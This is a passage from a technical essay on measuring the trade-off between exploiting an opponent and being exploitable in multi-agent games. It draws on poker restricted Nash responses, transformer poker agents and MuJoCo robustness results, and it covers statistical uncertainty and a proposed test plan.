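| Agent | Wins against the target | Its best exploiter wins |
|---|---|---|
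| Fixed | 55% | 65% |
| Freely adapting | 85% | 95% |
| Restrained | 75% | 70% |

The simplest method weights the two columns equally and subtracts the second from the first. The fixed agent and the freely adapting agent both score −10 points, and the restrained agent scores +5. The restrained agent ranks first, and the other two tie even though they have little in common.

Lanctot and colleagues rank their rock-paper-scissors bots by a single total, the population return minus the within-population exploitability. Two of the bots, Mod1Bot and SweetRock, have similar totals of 113 and 105, but Mod1Bot averages 57 points a game more than SweetRock and loses 49 points more to its worst opponent. Publishing both scores also lets readers check the total. The paper gives one learning agent a total of 8.10, but its return of −0.52 minus its exploitability of 8.62 is −9.14.

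A weighted difference makes the relative importance explicit. If $F$ is the agent's win rate against the target and $E$ is the exploiter's win rate against the agent, then

$$\text{score}=(1-w)F-wE$$

The freely adapting agent scores 10 points higher than the restrained agent on $F$ and 25 points higher on $E$, so the two tie when $10(1-w)=25w$, or $w\approx0.29$. The freely adapting agent leads below that weight, the restrained agent leads between that weight and 0.8, and the fixed agent leads above 0.8.

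The weight $w$ can be read as the share of games an agent plays against its most damaging opponent, with the rest played against the target. The agent's overall win rate is then its score plus $100w$ points. This addition is the same for every agent, so agents rank the same by either measure. In this example, free adaptation is the best choice only if fewer than 29% of games are against the most damaging opponent.

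This meaning depends on measuring both scores in the same units. Suppose an oracle wins 90% against the target. The fits of the three agents are then 0, 0.86 and 0.57, and their exploitabilities are at least 0.3, 0.9 and 0.4, with a win scored as 1 and a loss as −1. Replacing win rates with these normalised scores moves the crossing points from 0.29 and 0.8 to about 0.36 and 0.85. At a weight of 0.32, this changes the preferred agent from the restrained one to the freely adapting one.

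A cap makes sense when losses beyond some level are unacceptable. If no exploiter may win more than 80% of games, the restrained agent has the best fit among those that qualify. With a cap of 68%, only the fixed agent qualifies. However, a trained exploiter can show that an agent breaks the cap but not that it meets it.

Plotting the two scores avoids choosing a weight or a cap. The exploiter's win rate goes on the horizontal axis and the agent's win rate against the target on the vertical one. An agent is on the frontier if no other agent does at least as well on both scores and better on one. All three invented agents are on the frontier, so the plot doesn't identify a single best agent. A stronger exploiter can only move a point to the right, so the plot probably makes the agents look less exploitable than they are.

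Any such plot would benefit from a baseline that chooses randomly between the two policies. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) describes an agent that flips a biased coin before each game to choose between a best response and an equilibrium policy. In the invented example, an agent could use the freely adapted policy in one game out of six and the fixed policy otherwise. It would win 60% against the target, and if 65% and 95% are the true worst cases for the fixed and adapted policies, no exploiter could win more than 70% against it. The restrained agent has the same worst case but wins 75% against the target, 15 points more than this baseline.

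The cap can select an agent that no weighted score would rank first. Suppose a fourth agent wins 78% against the target and its best exploiter wins 85% against it. This agent is on the frontier, and a cap of 90% would select it. No weight puts it first, because a coin flip between the restrained and freely adapting agents would win 81% against the target, and no exploiter would win more than 85% against that mixture.

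### Restricted Nash response

Three agents give only three points on a plot, but in poker researchers can compute a whole frontier. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) start with a model of the opponent and change the rules of the game. Before each hand, a hidden coin flip determines whether the opponent must play as the model does, which happens with probability $p$, or can play in whatever way hurts the agent most. The agent's equilibrium policy in this changed game is called a restricted Nash response. It is an ordinary equilibrium policy when $p=0$ and a best response to the model when $p=1$.

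If $\hat\tau$ is the model, the agent maximises

$$p\,u(\pi,\hat\tau)+(1-p)\min_\sigma u(\pi,\sigma)$$

The minimum equals $v^*$ minus the exploitability of $\pi$, and $v^*$ is the same for every policy. A restricted Nash response therefore maximises $p$ times its return against the model minus $(1-p)$ times its exploitability.

Johanson and colleagues prove that for any $p$ above zero, no policy earns more against the model than the restricted Nash response without being more exploitable. A policy that did would have a higher weighted score, which is impossible because the restricted Nash response maximises that score. The response for each such $p$ therefore also solves the cap problem for some cap. McCracken and Bowling had earlier proposed maximising return under a cap directly, but their method was practical only in rock-paper-scissors.

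In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, the target plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. When $p$ is below 2/3, the restricted Nash response is uniform play, which has a fit and an exploitability of 0. Between 2/3 and 8/9, the response plays rock a third of the time and paper two thirds, for a fit of 0.67 and an exploitability of 0.33. Above 8/9, it always plays paper, and both scores are 1. Raising the fit from 0.67 to 1 therefore adds twice as much exploitability as raising it from 0 to 0.67.

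In Texas hold'em, Johanson and colleagues also found that, starting from a best response, a small sacrifice in winnings against the model greatly reduced exploitability. They then tested their policies against real programs in the full game. The table shows results against A80, a weak and highly exploitable program, in millibets per hand. A millibet is a thousandth of a small bet, and a player who always folds loses 750 millibets per hand.

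| Policy | Against A80 | Average over all 8 opponents | Average without A80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to a model of A80 | 1,048 | −148 | −318 |
| Restricted Nash response | 293 | 46 | 11 |
| Near-equilibrium | 41 | 56 | 58 |

The researchers chose $p$ so that the restricted response had an exploitability of about 100 in a simplified version of the game. This response won seven times as much from A80 as near-equilibrium play did and roughly broke even against the others, but near-equilibrium play had the higher average over all eight opponents. Exploiting A80 was worthwhile only for a player who expected to meet it more than about one time in six. The restricted response to A60, another weak program, won 582 against it and averaged 78 over all eight, so the better choice depended on how much could be won from the target.

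Restricted responses also lost less of their winnings when the model of the opponent was slightly wrong. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, differed only in how long their makers had run the same equilibrium calculation. Against S1239, a best response to S1239 won 106, while a best response to S1399 won only 75. The restricted response to S1239 won 111 against the same opponent, and the restricted response to S1399 won 105.

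Johanson and colleagues also built an adaptive player that chose among four ready-made responses during a 1,000-hand match. With restricted responses, it won more from two held-out programs written by other teams than near-equilibrium play did. With best responses, it did badly against the held-out programs, even though its average against the four programs it had prepared for looked good because it won so much from A80.

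In MuJoCo, training agents against several mixtures of a learning exploiter and an imitation of the target would give several points on a plot. The proof wouldn't apply because neither player would reach an exact equilibrium, so each agent would still need its own exploiters.

### Trusting the model only where there is data

A frontier drawn against a model can be misleading if the model is wrong. Johanson and Bowling tested this with a poker program similar to one called Orange, which could lose at most 28 millibets a game to any response within their simplified version of poker. They built a model of it from a million games. As $p$ rose, restricted Nash responses won more from the model, as expected, but did markedly worse against the real program. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising $p$ made the agent easier to exploit and less successful against its target.

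The source of the games mattered as well. A million games of the program playing itself were no use for building restricted responses, because the program never reached many of the situations that a different opponent could create. In those situations, the model called every bet. The best recordings came from games against a player that never folded and chose at random between calling and raising.

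Johanson and Bowling's solution, data-biased response, replaces the single probability $p$ with a separate one for each decision point $I$. If the recordings contain $n_I$ examples of the opponent acting there, one of their formulas is

$$P_{\text{conf}}(I)=P_{\max}\,\frac{n_I}{s+n_I}$$

where $P_{\max}$ is the highest confidence allowed and $s$ sets how quickly confidence grows. With $s=1$ and $P_{\max}=1$, a single observation gives a confidence of 0.5 and nine give 0.9. With no observations the confidence is zero, and the agent prepares for the most damaging play at that point.

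This formula did not overfit the model even with $P_{\max}=1$, and neither did a rule that gave the model no confidence until there were ten observations or one that raised confidence gradually over the first ten. A rule that gave full confidence after a single observation did overfit. With only 100 or 1,000 recorded games, the agent won very little extra under the gradual rule, but it became only slightly more exploitable as long as $P_{\max}$ was below 1. Under this rule, the agent could also learn something useful from games in which the program played itself.

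These results bear on the constrained self-play of Wu and colleagues. In their theory, they treat the recordings as fully reliable in every recorded situation and assume the worst case elsewhere, which is close to the rule that overfitted in poker. Their practical method only penalises departures from the recordings, so it may be less prone to overfitting, but five games per blocker leave many situations with very little data.

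Counting observations doesn't work directly in MuJoCo, because a simulated robot almost never returns to exactly the same state. Researchers could instead measure the distance to the nearest recorded states, or how much several imitation networks trained on the same games disagree. They would also need to test either measure against the real target, because a frontier drawn only against the imitation can show the wrong trend.

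### Trade-offs measured in poker

Two poker agents from 2026 illustrate the trade-off for an agent that adapts as it plays. Both played Leduc hold'em and use a transformer, a type of neural network that can draw on a long record of past hands. Their results are in big blinds per hand, where the big blind is the standard unit of betting.

*StratFormer* trains its agent to copy a mixture of equilibrium play and the best response to each training opponent. The weight on equilibrium play is 0.35 for an unexploitable opponent and falls to zero for one that a best response could beat by 0.40 or more. Against 12 held-out opponents, the agent won an average of 0.106 more than an equilibrium player did on the same deals. Against an equilibrium player, it did 0.050 worse.

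| Version of StratFormer | Average gain over equilibrium play | Result against equilibrium play |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | +0.106 | −0.050 |
| Best-response training only | +0.102 | −0.101 |
| Equal weight on both throughout | −0.042 | +0.010 |
| Less weight on predicting the opponent | +0.061 | −0.283 |

These figures suggest that some restraint made the agent safer without reducing its winnings, while too much restraint eliminated the gain. The comparison is rough because the reduced versions played one trial of 1,500 hands, while the full method played three trials of 3,000.

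The average gain also depends heavily on one opponent, an extremely aggressive player from whom the agent won an extra 0.821. Without that opponent, the average falls from 0.106 to 0.041. Dividing each gain by the most that a best response could have added gives an average fit of less than 0.1 over all twelve opponents. The agent did worse than equilibrium play against four of them, including a loss of 0.171 against a player who calls too often.

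*AlphaExploitem* includes a useful control in which the same trained agent plays with its record of past hands hidden. The researchers trained the agent in eight separate runs.

| Opponents | With history | History hidden | Average best response | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 1.10 | 0.54 | 1.53 | 0.57 |
| Held out | 1.16 | 0.52 | 1.92 | 0.46 |

The agent won slightly more from the held-out opponents, but they were also easier to exploit, and it won a smaller share of what they could have lost. The last column gives this share, calculated from the averages in the other columns. The winnings alone would make the agent look at least as good at adapting to unfamiliar opponents.

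By the end of training, AlphaExploitem nearly broke even against equilibrium play. As with L2E, breaking even with an equilibrium player doesn't show that an agent is hard to exploit, though both papers treat such results as evidence of safety. Neither paper reports how much a best response would win from the adapted agent.

Such a check is possible in poker but not in MuJoCo contests. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) note that a best-response calculation gives the worst case of any fixed strategy in games of this type, though it conventionally requires searching the whole game tree. In Leduc, a researcher could freeze the agent's record after 100 hands against the target and compute exactly how much an opponent could win from the next hand.

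### Which worst case to plot

For robots that act alone in MuJoCo, Andam and colleagues report ordinary performance next to performance under the strongest attack. The attackers aren't opposing players, but the results show what a frontier can look like with physical bodies. Six training methods produced these average rewards for a two-legged walker:

| Training method | No attack | Strongest attack |
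|---|---|---|
| WocaR-RL | 6,403 | 185 |
| SA-ATLA | 6,132 | 222 |
| SA-Reg | 6,129 | 401 |
| PA-ATLA | 5,781 | 1,624 |
| Advis | 4,627 | 2,155 |
| Radial | 3,114 | 543 |

Five of the six methods are on the frontier, and among them each gain in safety comes with some loss of ordinary performance. Only Radial is worse than another method on both scores. For a one-legged hopper, only SA-Reg and Advis are on the frontier, so a method that offers a steep trade-off with one body can be worse than another method on both scores with a different body. The walkers' rewards also varied widely, with standard deviations of up to about 2,100 under the strongest attack.

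The strongest attack is a single data point, so Andam and colleagues also report the average over the strongest few percent of attackers. For the walker, Advis was ahead of SA-Reg when they averaged over the strongest 2% or less, and SA-Reg was ahead when they included more. The mean and median over all attackers were less useful, because an agent with a few catastrophic failures could still come out ahead on them. A two-player test can report both the result against the strongest exploiter and the average over a small group, such as the top three. The strongest exploiter gives the best available lower bound on exploitability.

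### Uncertainty from games and from selection

Every point on these plots is an estimate. If an agent wins 75% of 400 independent games, the 95% interval is about 4 percentage points either way. Ten games give a very imprecise estimate, because 7 wins is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%.

Suppose each percentage in the invented example comes from 400 games. The freely adapting agent's 10-point lead over the restrained agent against the target has a margin of about 5.5 points, so the lead is real. But even if that margin were the only source of uncertainty, the weight at which the two agents tie could be anywhere between 0.15 and 0.38. The 5-point difference between the exploiters of the fixed and restrained agents has a margin of 6.5 points, so the true difference could be zero. In that case, the restrained agent would be better than the fixed one at every weight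 below 1. About 1,400 games per agent would usually be enough to detect a true difference of 5 points.

Testing both agents under the same conditions can reduce the noise. StratFormer and the equilibrium player it was compared with received identical cards, so differences between them didn't come from luckier deals. In MuJoCo, a tester can reuse starting positions and random seeds, but the benefit will probably be smaller because two bouts that start identically soon diverge once the agents move differently.

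Choosing the strongest exploiter by its score biases that score upward, so the published score has to come from fresh games. If five exploiters each have a true win rate of 60% and each play 100 games, the best result will be about 6 points too high on average. Reporting the average of the five instead would understate the worst case if their true win rates differ.

Selection also affects the agents. Andam and colleagues chose each method's final settings by testing candidates against the full set of attackers, then published results against the same attackers. This may make every method look somewhat more robust than it would against new attackers. It could also favour methods with more candidates.

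### Variation between training runs

An interval based on games describes one trained agent. To compare training methods, a tester has to repeat the training with new random seeds, because some runs produce better agents than others. If there are $S$ training runs and each agent plays $n$ games, the variance of the average result is

$$\frac{1}{S}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{run}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{game}}}{n}\right)$$

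Playing more games reduces only the second term. Suppose five runs of the invented fixed and restrained agents gave these win rates against the target, with 400 games each:

| Training run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 44% | 47% | 57% | 61% | 66% | 55% |
| Restrained | 62% | 70% | 75% | 80% | 88% | 75% |
| Gain | 18 | 23 | 18 | 19 | 22 | 20 |

The margin of error on the restrained agent's score is about 2 points if we treat its 2,000 games as one sample, and 12 points if we treat the five runs as the sample. The second figure is the right one for a claim about the training method, and even 10,000 games per run would leave it at about 12. The gain is much more certain, at 20 points with a margin of 3, because both agents in each run start from the same policy and a strong start helps both.

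Most published intervals cover only part of this variation. AlphaExploitem's intervals cover eight training runs, so they are evidence about the method. StratFormer's intervals cover three sets of hands but no variation between training runs. They also use a formula meant for large samples. With three sets, the margins should be about 2.2 times as wide, and the gain would then be clear against only five of the twelve opponents.

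An adaptive agent adds another level of variation, because the same trained agent can learn different things from different games against the same target. A thousand bouts played after one adaptation still measure only one adapted policy, so a tester should repeat the adaptation as well.

### A test plan

The following plan compares a fixed, a freely adapting and a restrained agent in a symmetric contest such as sumo between identical robots. Its numbers are suggestions, not established standards. It divides opponents and games into groups so that nothing that helped to choose a setting also provides a published score:

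| Group | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Training opponents | Train the agents |
| 3 tuning targets, with their own exploiters | Choose all settings, including the strength of the restraint |
| 5 held-out targets | Measure fit |
| New exploiters | Estimate exploitability |
| 200 selection games per exploiter | Choose the strongest exploiter |
| 2,000 new games per result | Calculate the published scores |

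The held-out targets come from separate training runs and include at least one clumsy opponent, one strong opponent and one with an unusual style. The tester writes down every setting before any agent plays against these targets.

The budgets are the same for every method:

- Five training runs, in each of which all three agents start from the same policy.
- 100 episodes of adaptation to each target, with tests of fit after 10, 30 and 100 episodes.
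- Ten exploiters for each final policy, each with 20 million training steps. Five start from random weights and five from policies that can already wrestle.
- The same range of exploiter settings for every agent, with the same access to the agent.

This adds up to 550 exploiters, which would take about 17,600 core-hours at the compute per exploiter that Gleave and colleagues reported. A smaller project could use fewer targets, but fewer than five training runs would provide little evidence about the methods.

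Several controls help to explain the results:

- An oracle that trains against each target in at least three runs, as the upper reference for fit.
- A copy of each adaptive agent that adapts to a different opponent of similar strength, to separate knowledge of the target from general practice.
- A coin-flip mixture of the fixed and freely adapting agents, to show whether the restraint is better than a simple compromise.
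- Every strong opponent already available, in case one of them beats an agent more often than the new exploiters do.
- A deliberately flawed policy with a known weakness, to check that the exploiters can find it.
- An opponent that plays like the target at first and then switches to the exploiter's policy, to test the learning rule. The tester chooses the moment of the switch in one set of matches and scores it in another.

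For each training run, the tester takes the result in new games of the strongest opponent found, then averages these results over the five runs. Taking the maximum over all the runs would describe only the agent that did worst. Each target should have its own table, because an average across targets could hide one against which adaptation failed. The table below shows the format for one target. Its figures are invented, and the margins are 95% intervals over training runs.

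| Result | Fixed | Freely adapting | Restrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against the target | 55% ± 12 | 85% ± 8 | 75% ± 12 |
| Gain from adapting, in points | – | 30 ± 4 | 20 ± 3 |
| Oracle's wins against the target | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Fit | 0 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Strongest exploiter's wins | 65% ± 9 | 95% ± 3 | 70% ± 8 |
| Change in exploiter's wins from adapting, in points | – | 30 ± 8 | 5 ± 6 |
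| Steps until an exploiter wins half its games | 6 million | 1 million | 5 million |
| Switching opponent's wins over a whole match | – | 78% ± 7 | 66% ± 8 |

The adaptation budget, the number of exploiters and their training steps go in the caption. The plot of both scores goes beside the table, with each training run as a separate point. In this invented example, adapting freely clearly made the agent easier to exploit. For the restrained agent, the change of 5 points is within the margin of 6, so it is unclear whether adapting had an effect. More training runs would help resolve this more than more games would.
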